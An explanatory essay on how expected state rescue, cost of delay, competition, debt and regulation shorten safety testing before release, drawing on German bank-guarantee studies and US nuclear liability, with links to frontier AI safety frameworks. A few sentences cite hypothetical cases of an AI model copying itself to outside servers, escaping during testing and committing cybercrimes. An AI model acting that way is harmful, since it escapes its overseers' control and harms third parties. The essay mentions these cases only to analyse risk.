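# How state support and capital intensity shape safety testing and release decisions

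## The choice between more testing and earlier release

Safety testing is the work a company does before release to find out how a product can cause harm and how likely that harm is. Makers of medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and AI models all do it, but none of them can keep testing until the risk is zero. At some point the company decides when to release the product, to whom, and with what restrictions. Across industries, four conditions affect this release decision: whether the owners expect the state to rescue them after a failure, how much capital earns nothing while they wait, how close their rivals are, and how independent the regulator is.

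Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each of these three companies publishes a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the developer trains it further or releases it. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), these frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased, but they don't specify how to time the release of a model that passes.

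### Who gains and who bears the harm

Longer testing lowers the chance of an accident but delays release. The cost of delay is what the company loses in revenue, interest and position against rivals for each further month before release. The owners bear that cost themselves, but they bear only part of the harm if the product turns out to be dangerous, because an accident also hurts people who neither own the company nor had any say in its timetable. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and whoever makes the decision has no financial reason to count it.

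Customers have somewhat more protection than bystanders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a study of whether insurers could discipline AI developers, separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who can see a danger will pay less for the product or go elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to test, though a weaker one when customers know little about the product's safety. People who live near a reactor can't apply this pressure because they aren't the ones buying the product. The same distinction applies to AI. A coding agent that introduces a bug into a client's core platform harms a customer, while a model that copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes harms third parties.

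### A simple model of the testing period

Suppose that testing removes risk at a steady rate. Let p₀ be the probability of a serious accident if the company releases the product untested, and let t be the number of months of testing. After t months the probability has fallen to p₀·e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly testing finds and removes hazards. The owners expect to lose ℓ if the accident happens, and each month of delay costs them d. Their expected total cost is then:

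p₀·e^(−kt)·ℓ + d·t

Testing shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. One more month is worth roughly k·p₀·e^(−kt)·ℓ to the owners, an amount that declines as fewer hazards remain to be found, and they do best to stop once it has declined to d. Solving for t gives the owners' best testing time:

t* = ln(k·p₀·ℓ/d)/k

Software engineers have used a formula of this form for decades. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, trace it to work by Okumoto and Goel in 1980; Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release in 1983. The software version replaces p₀ with the number of hidden faults and ℓ with the extra expense of repairing a fault after release. If k·p₀·ℓ is no larger than d, even the first month of testing costs the owners more than it saves them, so they release at once. *Non Homogeneous Poisson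 Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) likewise finds that the cheapest policy for software is no testing when testing or delay is expensive enough.

As an invented example, suppose k is 0.5 a month, so that each month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that p₀ is 0.2, ℓ is $20 billion and d is $0.2 billion. The owners' best testing time is then 4.6 months, which leaves a 2% chance of an accident at release. If an accident would also do $180 billion of harm to outsiders, the total loss is $200 billion. The best testing time for everyone together is then 9.2 months, which leaves a 0.2% chance of an accident.

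The two dates differ because of an externality, the losses that fall on outsiders. Delaying release from 4.6 to 9.2 months would cost the owners about $0.92 billion and reduce their own expected losses by only $0.36 billion, so an owner who looks only at the company's accounts would not wait. But the delay would also reduce outsiders' expected losses by $3.24 billion, which would leave society as a whole well ahead.

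The figure of 9.2 months omits outsiders who benefit from having the product sooner, such as patients waiting for a medicine. If each month of delay cost them a further $0.2 billion, the best time for everyone would drop to 7.8 months, so more testing is not always better, even for the public.

### How rescue, rivals, debt and regulation enter

The formula depends on the ratio of ℓ to d. With k at 0.5, halving the owners' loss or doubling the cost of delay shortens the testing period by 1.4 months, whatever the starting point. All the figures below are illustrative.

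| Case | Owners' loss ℓ | Cost of delay d, per month | Testing time | Accident probability at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20bn | $0.2bn | 4.6 months | 2% |
| Harm to outsiders counted in full | $200bn | $0.2bn | 9.2 months | 0.2% |
| State spares owners half the time | $10bn | $0.2bn | 3.2 months | 4% |
| Same rescue, but state backing doubles what owners stand to lose | $20bn | $0.2bn | 4.6 months | 2% |
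| A rival doubles the cost of delay | $20bn | $0.4bn | 3.2 months | 4% |
| Company borrows $60bn at 8% | $20bn | $0.6bn | 2.4 months | 6% |

**Rescue.** In the worked example, a state that rescues the owners after half of all accidents halves their expected loss, and testing falls from 4.6 to 3.2 months. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. State support can also lengthen testing by raising franchise value, the future profits that a firm loses if it closes. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, describe an imaginary bank with little capital and few prospects. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because success would pay well and failure would cost them almost nothing, and insured depositors have little reason to object. The start-up flourishes, the bank gains a profitable long-term client,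 and its owners become cautious because they now have something to lose. A government that favours a company with contracts or protection from competitors may create the same kind of stake. In the worked example, backing that doubles the owners' stake exactly cancels the effect of the rescue, and testing returns to 4.6 months. Whether state support shortens testing therefore depends on which effect is larger, which theory alone cannot settle.

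**Limited assets.** Even without state support, owners can be careless if their company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Its larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. Suppose the $20 billion in the worked example is everything the owners have in the company, and an accident would wipe it out. The testing period would then stay at 4.6 months even if a court awarded outsiders their full $180 billion.

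Shavell also proved that when injurers must pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. The testing formula has the same property. The owners in the example would not test if they had less than $2 billion at stake. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that has taken the legally required care owes nothing and so has a much stronger incentive to reach that level.

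A close competitor raises the cost of delay, d, because the company may permanently lose customers to it with each month of waiting. Doubling d shortens testing to 3.2 months in the example. Competition can also reduce the other side of the ratio, the owners' stake. Demsetz and colleagues describe how new competitors eroded the franchise value of American banks from the 1970s. If the rival also halved the owners' stake, testing would fall to 1.8 months. The simple formula takes d as given, whereas in race models each company's haste depends on that of the others.

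**Debt.** Interest of 8% on $60 billion comes to $4.8 billion a year, or $0.4 billion a month. Adding the monthly figure to d cuts testing to 2.4 months, the shortest time in the table. The calculation assumes that the company will repay the loan from the product's revenue, so each month of delay adds a month of interest. Interest that the company would owe regardless of the release date is not a cost of delay.

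**Regulation.** A regulator can set a minimum testing time t. This changes the owners' decision only if the minimum is longer than the time they would otherwise choose. In the starting case, a six-month rule would lower the accident probability to about 1%, while a four-month rule would change nothing. In regulatory capture, an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest. This lowers the minimum or weakens the checks behind it, so a rule may stay in force without constraining anyone.

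### What the model leaves out

Companies do not know k and p₀, and misjudging them has serious consequences. Suppose that the owners in the starting case believe the untested product has a 2% chance of causing an accident when the true figure is 20%. If they follow the formula, they will release immediately, at ten times the risk they think they are taking. The effects of errors about k are harder to predict. If testing works half as fast as in the starting case, the best testing time rises to 6.4 months, and the released product still has a 4% chance of causing an accident instead of 2%.

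Nagaraju and Fiondella measured how much such uncertainty can cost. They replayed a historical record of 397 software faults, re-estimated the best release date as the faults came in, and compared the cost of each possible decision with the lowest possible cost in hindsight. Following the formula's first recommendation to release cost about 21% more than the minimum. Waiting for another 20 rounds of estimates reduced the excess to about 5%. These percentages will not transfer to other products, because the study used one dataset and assumed that it contained every fault in the software. The cause of the error is more general, however. Early estimates rest on few failures, so a company that acts on the first favourable one may stop testing too soon.

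The formula also assumes a single release date, while *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a spectrum from staged access through hosted services and downloadable weights to fully open systems. Staged release means giving the product to some users before others. It changes every term in the calculation, since early users bring in revenue and uncover hazards, while an accident among them may do less damage. Landolt and colleagues modelled an AI developer that gives a new model to software defenders first and to the public, including attackers, later. The developer chooses the length of this head start by weighing the defenders' gain against the losses from delaying general release. In their results, a head start served both the developer and the defenders better than immediate release or complete withholding. They cite a real example from Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos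 Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

The modelled result deserves some caution, because Landolt and colleagues took their capability estimates from a panel of language models. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the value of a head start also depends on whether attackers can obtain a similar model elsewhere, how many defenders get early access, and whether those defenders deploy their fixes.

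Managers sometimes make the decision instead of owners, and either may have motives other than profit. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) argue in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* that managers' aversion to risk may offset the excessive risk-taking that deposit insurance encourages in owners. A manager whose career depends on one company has more to fear from its collapse than a shareholder with many investments. Managers and founders may also want to release first for prestige or hold back out of conscience, but ℓ and d include these motives only if someone assigns them a monetary value.

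Some accidents could kill the owners along with everyone else. No rescue could compensate them for that, and the harm would no longer fall only on outsiders, so even a purely selfish owner would have strong reason to test for longer. That reason weakens if the owner doubts that the danger is real. It also weakens if a rival seems likely to release an equally dangerous product anyway, because waiting would then cost the owner money without removing the threat. The formula also leaves out accidents that happen during testing, such as Trout's example of an AI model that escapes and commits cybercrimes.

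### How researchers isolate one cause

These forces are difficult to measure in real companies because they tend to occur together. A firm that expects a rescue is often also large, indebted and close to its regulator, so a simple comparison with other firms would mix their effects. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some firms and not others, and measure its effect.

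The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes the best-known example, which comes from labour economics. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger followed employment at fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border. They could have learned little from New Jersey alone, because a recession or a bad winter could have changed employment at the same time. They used Pennsylvania as a control group to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

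They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time jobs, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey, a gain of 0.59, and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, a loss of 2.16. The difference is 2.75 jobs in New Jersey's favour, which does not support the common belief that a higher minimum wage must reduce employment. The two states did not need to start at the same level, because the method compares changes.

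The same arithmetic applies when a government withdraws its guarantee from one group of banks but not another. It assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers can make this assumption more plausible by checking that the groups moved together beforehand, but they cannot prove it, and a second event that affects only one group will distort the result. When firms compete closely, those in the control group may also change their behaviour in response to what happens to their rivals, and then they no longer show what would have happened without the event.

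The results of even a sound comparison may not apply to other kinds of firms. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed that when participants can choose how to respond, a natural experiment reveals the effect only on those whose behaviour it changed. An estimate from small banks that lost a guarantee is evidence about similar banks. Applying it to an aircraft manufacturer or an AI developer requires a separate argument that their owners face similar incentives.

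## Evidence from banking on expected rescue

Expected rescue is the belief of a firm or its lenders that the state will cover the firm's losses if it fails. Most of the evidence on how this belief changes behaviour comes from banking, where rescues are common and supervisors keep detailed records. The banking studies measure credit risk, which is the chance that a bank's borrowers will not repay or that the bank itself will fail. They do not measure product testing, so they show how owners and lenders respond when someone else will bear part of a loss, but not whether a manufacturer would test less.

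### Guarantees, insurance and soft budgets

An explicit guarantee is a legal promise, and Germany's public banks had two until 2001. According to *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014), the government guaranteed all of the banks' debts and had to supply the capital they needed to stay in business. Lenders may expect a rescue even without such a promise, because they believe that a bank is "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would do more damage than the government could accept.

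Insurance differs from both because the insured firm pays for its cover. If the premium rises with risk, a careless firm pays more even if it never fails, whereas a firm that expects a free rescue pays nothing for the risk it adds.

The soft budget constraint is a firm's well-founded expectation that an outside funder, usually the state, will cover its overspending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. Unlike a rescue, which follows a failure, this support may continue year after year without the firm ever coming close to closing.

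Governments can announce that they will not pay, but they may find it hard to keep their word. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that even a funder with purely financial motives may continue to support a poor project, because once money has been spent, finishing the project may lose less than abandoning it. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, describe the same difficulty in bank supervision. The authorities decide only after a bank is in trouble, when rescuing it may be cheaper than closing it, so bankers have little reason to believe an earlier threat not to rescue it. In their model, the authorities can limit moral hazard only by keeping banks uncertain about which of them would receive help.

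### Two opposed predictions

Let P be the probability that a bank gets into distress, π the probability that it is then rescued, and V its franchise value. The bank closes with probability P·(1 − π), so the owners' expected loss is:

P·(1 − π)·V

(1 − π)·V corresponds to the owners' loss ℓ in the earlier model of testing. As in that model, a higher chance of rescue lowers the loss, while state backing can raise V, which for a bank happens through lower borrowing costs.

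If the chance of rescue rises from zero to π, franchise value V must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − π) for the two effects to cancel. It must double when the chance is 50%, as in the earlier example, and grow tenfold when the chance is 90%. A nearly certain rescue is therefore likely to make owners less careful, even when the backing is very profitable for them.

The formula assumes that owners keep their bank after a rescue. Governments often protect only the lenders and let shareholders lose their money, but this can still encourage the bank to take risks. Lenders who expect to be repaid anyway have less reason to monitor the bank or charge it more for taking risks. Fischer and colleagues call the lenders' restraining influence "market discipline". When a guarantee ends, stronger market discipline should make the bank safer, but the loss of franchise value should make it riskier.

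### German banks with different chances of rescue

Banks are rescued only after they get into trouble, so simply comparing rescued and unrescued banks would reveal little about moral hazard. Researchers need banks whose chances of rescue differ for reasons unrelated to their own risk. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics as a source of such differences. They studied distress and rescues among German banks from 1995 to 2006, and their working paper covers 3,517 banks.

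Dam and Koetter counted only rescues by insurance funds that the banking associations ran, not rescues by the government. Politicians still had influence, because many sat on banks' supervisory boards and some helped govern the regional associations. Rescues were less likely around state elections and more likely in states that had often rescued banks before. Conservative state governments were more willing to support a bank when they had a large lead over the opposition.

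Dam and Koetter first used the records of distressed banks to estimate how regional conditions and a bank's own features affected its chance of rescue. They then predicted that chance for every bank, including healthy ones, and tested whether banks more likely to be rescued got into distress more often. They controlled for size, profitability, loan quality and the local economy.

Banks that were more likely to be rescued got into distress more often. When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, a large but realistic difference between banks, the yearly probability of distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. The working paper reported a rise from 6.2% to 9.9% when the chance of rescue increased from about 38% to 89%. At that rate, each additional percentage point in the chance of rescue adds about 0.07 percentage points to the probability of distress.

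This estimate depends on the assumption that regional politics affects bank risk only through rescues. A later study supports part of that assumption. Bian, Haselmann and colleagues (2020), in *The Political Economy of Decentralization*, examined 148 cases of distress among German savings banks and found no relation between the timing of distress and local elections. Past rescues are a weaker basis for comparison, because a state that often rescued banks may differ from other states in ways that also affect risk.

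Another problem is that a bank counted as distressed if it received new capital or had to merge with a healthier bank. A generous fund might help banks that a stricter fund would leave alone, which would raise the recorded number of distressed banks even if none had taken more risk. Dam and Koetter's other measures make this explanation less likely. Where rescue was more probable, banks also had more bad loans and a smaller margin between their usual profits and insolvency, although their core capital ratios did not differ significantly.

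Government ownership does not explain the result either, since the effect was larger when Dam and Koetter excluded the savings banks. Most of the remaining banks were small cooperatives owned by their members. They found no significant effect among banks incorporated as public companies, which they attribute to the small number of such banks and not to better control by shareholders.

### The end of the savings-bank guarantee

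Germany's savings banks provide a more direct test because they lost an explicit guarantee. Private banks had complained that the guarantee gave public banks an unfair advantage, and the dispute ended in July 2001 with a decision to phase it out. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, attribute the decision to a lawsuit, while Fischer and colleagues describe a surprise compromise between Germany and the European Commission. In both accounts, the pressure came from outside the savings banks and not from a financial crisis, so the event is useful as a natural experiment.

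In the working paper *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (2010), Gropp and his co-authors linked 452 savings banks to 87,702 business customers, using data from 1996 to 2006. They judged each customer's credit risk by its Z-score, which combines figures from the company's accounts, such as profit, sales and debt. A higher score means a safer borrower. They did not use the banks' own ratings because a bank might revise them once it loses a guarantee.

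After 2001 the average borrower's Z-score rose by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%, or about €100,000. The banks had stopped lending to many of their riskiest customers and set stricter standards for new ones. The remaining customers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, even though they were safer. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers put the changes at 7% for the Z-score, 13% for loan size and 0.57 percentage points for interest rates, so the direction of each change is the same but the exact sizes are less certain.

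These comparisons over time could reflect a general change in German banking, so Gropp and colleagues used 877 other banks that had never had the guarantee as a control group. They lacked customer records for these banks, so they compared each bank's own distance from insolvency, on a logarithmic scale where higher means safer. The savings banks' average rose by 0.50, from 3.18 to 3.68, while the other banks' average fell by 0.64, from 4.26 to 3.62. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.14 in the savings banks' favour.

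More than half of this difference comes from the control group becoming riskier. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which could explain the increase in risk. But some customers the savings banks turned away may also have gone to competitors, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of removing the guarantee.

The researchers also compared the savings banks with each other, dividing them into those with riskier and safer customers before 2001. The average Z-score then rose by 0.29 in the riskier group and by 0.08 in the safer one, as one would expect if the riskier banks had relied more on the guarantee. Banks with unusually weak customers might have improved somewhat anyway, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the reform.

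Investors also took the change seriously. In the weeks around the announcement, the extra interest that savings banks paid on their bonds over safe government debt rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the figure for other banks hardly changed.

### Why the Landesbanken took more risk

The same reform had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, large regional banks that belonged to the German states and the local savings banks. Fischer and colleagues examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, most of which several banks had made jointly. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks. Afterwards, their average Z-score fell by about half a point relative to other banks' borrowers, which means they became riskier. The Landesbanken did not charge for this extra risk. After 2001, their interest rates were 0.27 to 0.66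 percentage points lower than other banks' rates, depending on which differences between loans the researchers took into account.

The banks kept much of this risk. Their share of each loan rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to other lead banks. They also sponsored investment vehicles that bought mortgage-backed and similar securities with short-term borrowing. By 2006, seven Landesbanken backed 8.4% of the worldwide market for this type of borrowing.

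Fischer and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of franchise value. Landesbanken relied heavily on selling bonds, so they could expect much higher borrowing costs once the guarantee ended, and their expected future profits fell at once. Their lenders had no new reason to watch them, because for four years the banks could still issue guaranteed bonds that matured by the end of 2015. Many Landesbanken used those years to borrow cheaply and invest the money. The banks whose credit ratings were later cut the most, and which therefore had the most to lose from the reform, moved furthest towards risky borrowers.

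The four-year transition cannot be the whole explanation, because the savings banks went through it too. The two groups differed in how they raised money and in how likely they still were to be rescued.

| | Savings banks | Landesbanken |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of funds | Insured customer deposits | Bonds and other market funding |
| Franchise value after 2001 | Probably little changed | Much lower; credit ratings later fell by two to six steps |
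| Chance of state rescue after 2001 | Probably lower, since most banks were small | Still substantial, since the banks were large and state-owned |
| Borrowers' credit risk | Fell | Rose |
| Interest charged to borrowers | Rose | Fell relative to other banks |

The owners' expected loss, P·(1 − π)·V, accounts for both results. The savings banks' owners had more to lose from failure if their banks' chance of rescue π fell while V stayed about the same, and the Landesbanken's owners had less to lose if π stayed high while V fell. Neither study measured π and V for both groups, so this explanation is an inference. The studies also covered different customers, mainly small firms in one and larger companies in the other.

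Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they withdraw guarantees. The evidence also suggests that a government should consider whether a company will still expect a rescue after the guarantee ends. If it does, it may take more risk once it loses the cheap funding than it did under the guarantee.

### The effect on unprotected rivals

A guarantee can also affect banks that do not have one. In Hakenes and Schnabel's *Banks without Parachutes*, a protected bank expands and competes harder for deposits, which reduces its rivals' profit margins. The rivals then have less franchise value to lose, so they take more risk.

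Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel tested this prediction in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (2011). The 2010 working paper version describes a sample of more than 5,000 banks in 30 wealthy countries in 2003. The researchers estimated each bank's chance of rescue mainly from the rating agency Fitch's assessments of how likely outside support was. They then scored each bank by multiplying each competitor's chance of rescue by that competitor's market share and adding up the results. For example, a bank with two protected rivals, one with 30% of the market and a 90% chance of rescue and another with 20% and a 50% chance, would score 37%.

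Banks with higher scores took more risk. When the score was ten percentage points higher, problem loans, which averaged 2.8% of total assets, were 0.56 percentage points higher. The increase was 0.42 points after the researchers accounted for differences between types of bank. Equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses, was also lower where rivals had more protection.

The same study found no sign that a bank's own protection made it riskier, except when the bank was publicly owned. This fits the result for savings banks, which are public, but is harder to reconcile with Dam and Koetter, who found moral hazard among private cooperatives as well. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Dam and Koetter compared banks within one country and used regional politics to isolate the chance of rescue. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel compared banks across many countries in a single year,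 and assumed that private banks without a rating had no chance of rescue. Dam and Koetter's design is better suited to measuring the effect of a bank's own protection.

The finding about rivals has a similar weakness, because countries with many protected banks may differ in other ways that affect risk. The German reform does not clearly support the finding either. The theory implies that competitors should have become safer after the savings banks lost their guarantee, but they became riskier. The recession, or the arrival of customers whom savings banks had refused, may have hidden any benefit. The effect on rivals is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the chance of rescue affects a bank's own risk.

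### Rescues and expectations since 2008

Lenders infer from each rescue how likely the next one is. In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve supported the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to J.P. Morgan by guaranteeing creditors' claims worth $30 billion. Six months later the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. *Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (Hett and Schmidt, 2013) examines how both events changed investors' expectations of bailouts.

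Researchers compared movements in a company's share price with the cost of insuring its debt. When a company becomes riskier, the value of its debt should become more sensitive to bad news. However, a rescue protects lenders but not shareholders, so lenders who expect one have less reason to react. If they see a 50% chance of rescue, the link between debt and share prices is half as strong as it would otherwise be.

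This link weakened for investment banks and other large financial companies after the rescue of Bear Stearns. It almost disappeared across the financial sector after Lehman's failure, even though one purpose of letting Lehman fail had been to restore market discipline. Investors apparently concluded from the turmoil that followed, and from the support given to other companies, that the government would not allow another such failure. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable change for companies outside finance, so investors did not take the bank rescues as a sign that the state would protect other industries.

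Prices reflect what investors expected but don't measure how the banks behaved. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied that behaviour in a 2014 paper on American banks that applied for federal aid during the crisis. They found that banks which received aid went on to make riskier loans and buy riskier securities. The banks' capital ratios improved at the same time, because much of the added risk lay within categories that the rules treated as equally safe. A regulator who looked only at the ratios would have thought these banks had become more cautious.

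Expectations of rescue can also decline. Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu compared the borrowing costs of the largest American banks before and after Lehman's failure. They concluded that investors considered a government bailout much less likely in the years after the crisis, when new laws made it easier to impose losses on a failing bank's lenders. This is consistent with the findings of Hett and Schmidt, who studied the months of the crisis itself.

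When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the US authorities protected all of their depositors, including those with balances above the insured limit of $250,000, but not their shareholders. Neither bank was among the giants usually considered "too big to fail". A company's size and legal status are therefore imperfect guides to whether the state will step in, and large depositors at other banks may now expect more protection than they are legally guaranteed.

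### Conditions that reduced risk

German supervisors could act against a bank before it failed, and Dam and Koetter's working paper tests which of these actions reduced moral hazard. It sorts them into warnings, restrictions on business, fines, and interference with management, such as rejecting an appointment, limiting a manager's responsibilities or sending in a supervisory officer.

Only actions against management and, less reliably, fines weakened the link between expected rescue and distress. Actions against managers lowered the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points on average, and fines lowered it by 0.45 points. Warnings and business restrictions did not weaken the link, although they may have reduced risk in other ways. Managers lose little from a warning, but losing their position or being fined punishes them personally for taking risks, even if the bank can count on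 help.

The finding about managers holds when Dam and Koetter measure risk by distress, but disappears when they use other measures. The effect of fines is more consistent across measures, but supervisors rarely imposed fines, so the estimate is based on few cases. The evidence suggests that penalties with real consequences work better than warnings, but does not show which penalty works best.

Premiums that rise with risk may also reduce risk-taking. German savings banks pay into regional support funds, and their contributions originally did not depend on how risky they were. In December 2003 the savings banks' organisation announced that riskier banks would pay more and that the funds would gain stronger powers to intervene. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler found that savings banks' borrowers became safer still between 2004 and 2006, but they could not separate the effect of the new rules from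 a delayed response to the loss of the state guarantee.

The terms of a rescue affect what happens afterwards. Bian and colleagues compared savings banks rescued by local politicians with those rescued by the state-level savings bank association. The association imposed stricter terms, usually shrinking the bank or merging it with a neighbour, so the local politician lost some or all control over it. Politicians tended to preserve the bank and its lending to favoured firms.

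Bian and colleagues used the timing of elections to separate the effect of the rescuer from the condition of the bank. Local politicians were about 30% less likely to provide money in the year before an election than in the year after, so the association handled more of the banks that got into trouble before an election. Over the next five years, rescue by the association lowered the share of bad loans by 2.9 percentage points and raised the capital ratio by 1.2 points compared with rescue by a politician. These figures apply only to banks whose rescuer depended on the election date, and they don't distinguish the effect of the tougher terms from that of removing a politician's control.

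## Liability limits, advance purchases and rescued manufacturers

Banks usually receive public money after they get into trouble, but manufacturers may receive it earlier or be protected from lawsuits instead. A rescue reduces ℓ, the owners' loss after an accident, by saving an insolvent company. The United States rescued General Motors in 2009, and in 1971 it guaranteed loans to keep the aircraft maker Lockheed out of bankruptcy. A liability cap limits what a company owes its victims, while an indemnity is a promise to pay their claims for the company. Both can reduce ℓ even for a company in no danger of failing. With an advance purchase, the state pays for a product before anyone knows whether it works, which mainly affects d, the monthly cost of delay. State shareholding changes neither ℓ nor d directly, but it gives the government a stake in the profits of a company that it also regulates.

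Shavell's work implies that a liability cap makes owners less careful only if they could have paid more than the cap. For a utility with $10 billion in assets, a $16 billion cap would spare its owners nothing, but a $1 billion cap would spare them up to $9 billion.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, according to Trout. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) says the law was meant to ensure that there would be money for victims and to remove the threat of enormous claims that kept private companies out of the industry. The law originally limited liability to $560 million per accident, with private insurers covering the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million.

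In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal share with retrospective premiums, which reactor operators pay only after an accident. The industry's coverage grew with each new reactor. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, that coverage exceeded $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

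1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every plant site must carry this cover, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
2. All operators share the damage above $500 million, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this layer holds about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, each operator can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

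The layers total about $16.3 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has committed only to consider further relief. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion, so the current US limit would cover about 8% of a similar loss. An operator who expects taxpayers to help with the rest has less reason to prevent an accident. This form of moral hazard is called charity hazard, and it can arise whether or not the company is insolvent.

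An operator's payment under the second layer also does not depend on how carefully it runs its own plant. Operators owe the same share for every large reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, each operator would pay about $47 million per reactor, including the operator whose reactor failed, which would bear about 1% of the harm it had caused.

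The first layer of insurance is more sensitive to risk. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that provides it, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. It also seems to have judged the overall danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from the pool's premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned estimate from the 1970s was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

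### Why self-policing came after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident had no detectable effects on health, and insurers eventually paid about $71 million in liability claims and legal costs, well within the first layer of cover. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million and took around 12 years. Price-Anderson limits claims from the public but did not reduce the cost of the cleanup, so owners still had a strong financial reason to avoid a meltdown.

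The industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it covers. According to Marsh's *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, many operators had no cover in 1979 for income lost during a shutdown. NEIL began offering that cover in 1980, along with additional insurance for damage to the plants.

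Since 1975 every operator had been liable for part of the damage from accidents at other companies' plants. In theory this gave them a reason to watch each other, but they did not set up an effective body to do so until after the accident. Trout attributes the delay to the timing of the payments, because retrospective premiums cost nothing until an accident occurs. The sums were also small, at most $5 million per reactor for each operator in 1979. Trout overstates in saying that the industry had no mutual insurer before the accident, since *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* dates the first American nuclear mutual to 1973. However, that mutual insured the plants, not the industry's liability to the public.

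Three Mile Island showed utilities how much they could lose through a competitor's mistake. Public opposition and stricter regulation affected companies that had nothing to do with the accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in his history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, other utilities pressed the two companies to settle before the trial exposed more of the industry's failings.

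Accounts differ on how far the government prompted the industry to act. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's creation to a recommendation from President Carter's commission on the accident. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that utility executives set it up before the commission published its final report. The executives may have wanted to avoid stricter rules, in which case the government influenced them even without a formal recommendation.

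INPO has no legal authority over utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted, and it relies mainly on pressure from other members. Operators have little choice about joining, although membership is nominally voluntary. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage at each site, only NEIL sells that insurance, and NEIL accepts only INPO members. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections when it sets its premiums. A utility that ignores a poor grade therefore pays for its carelessness before any accident, which it would not do under retrospective premiums alone.

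The effect on safety is harder to establish. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that a 1998 MIT modelling study credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The United States has also had no comparable accident since 1979. But serious accidents were already rare, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from INPO. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation and an argument for a mutual insurer of AI developers.

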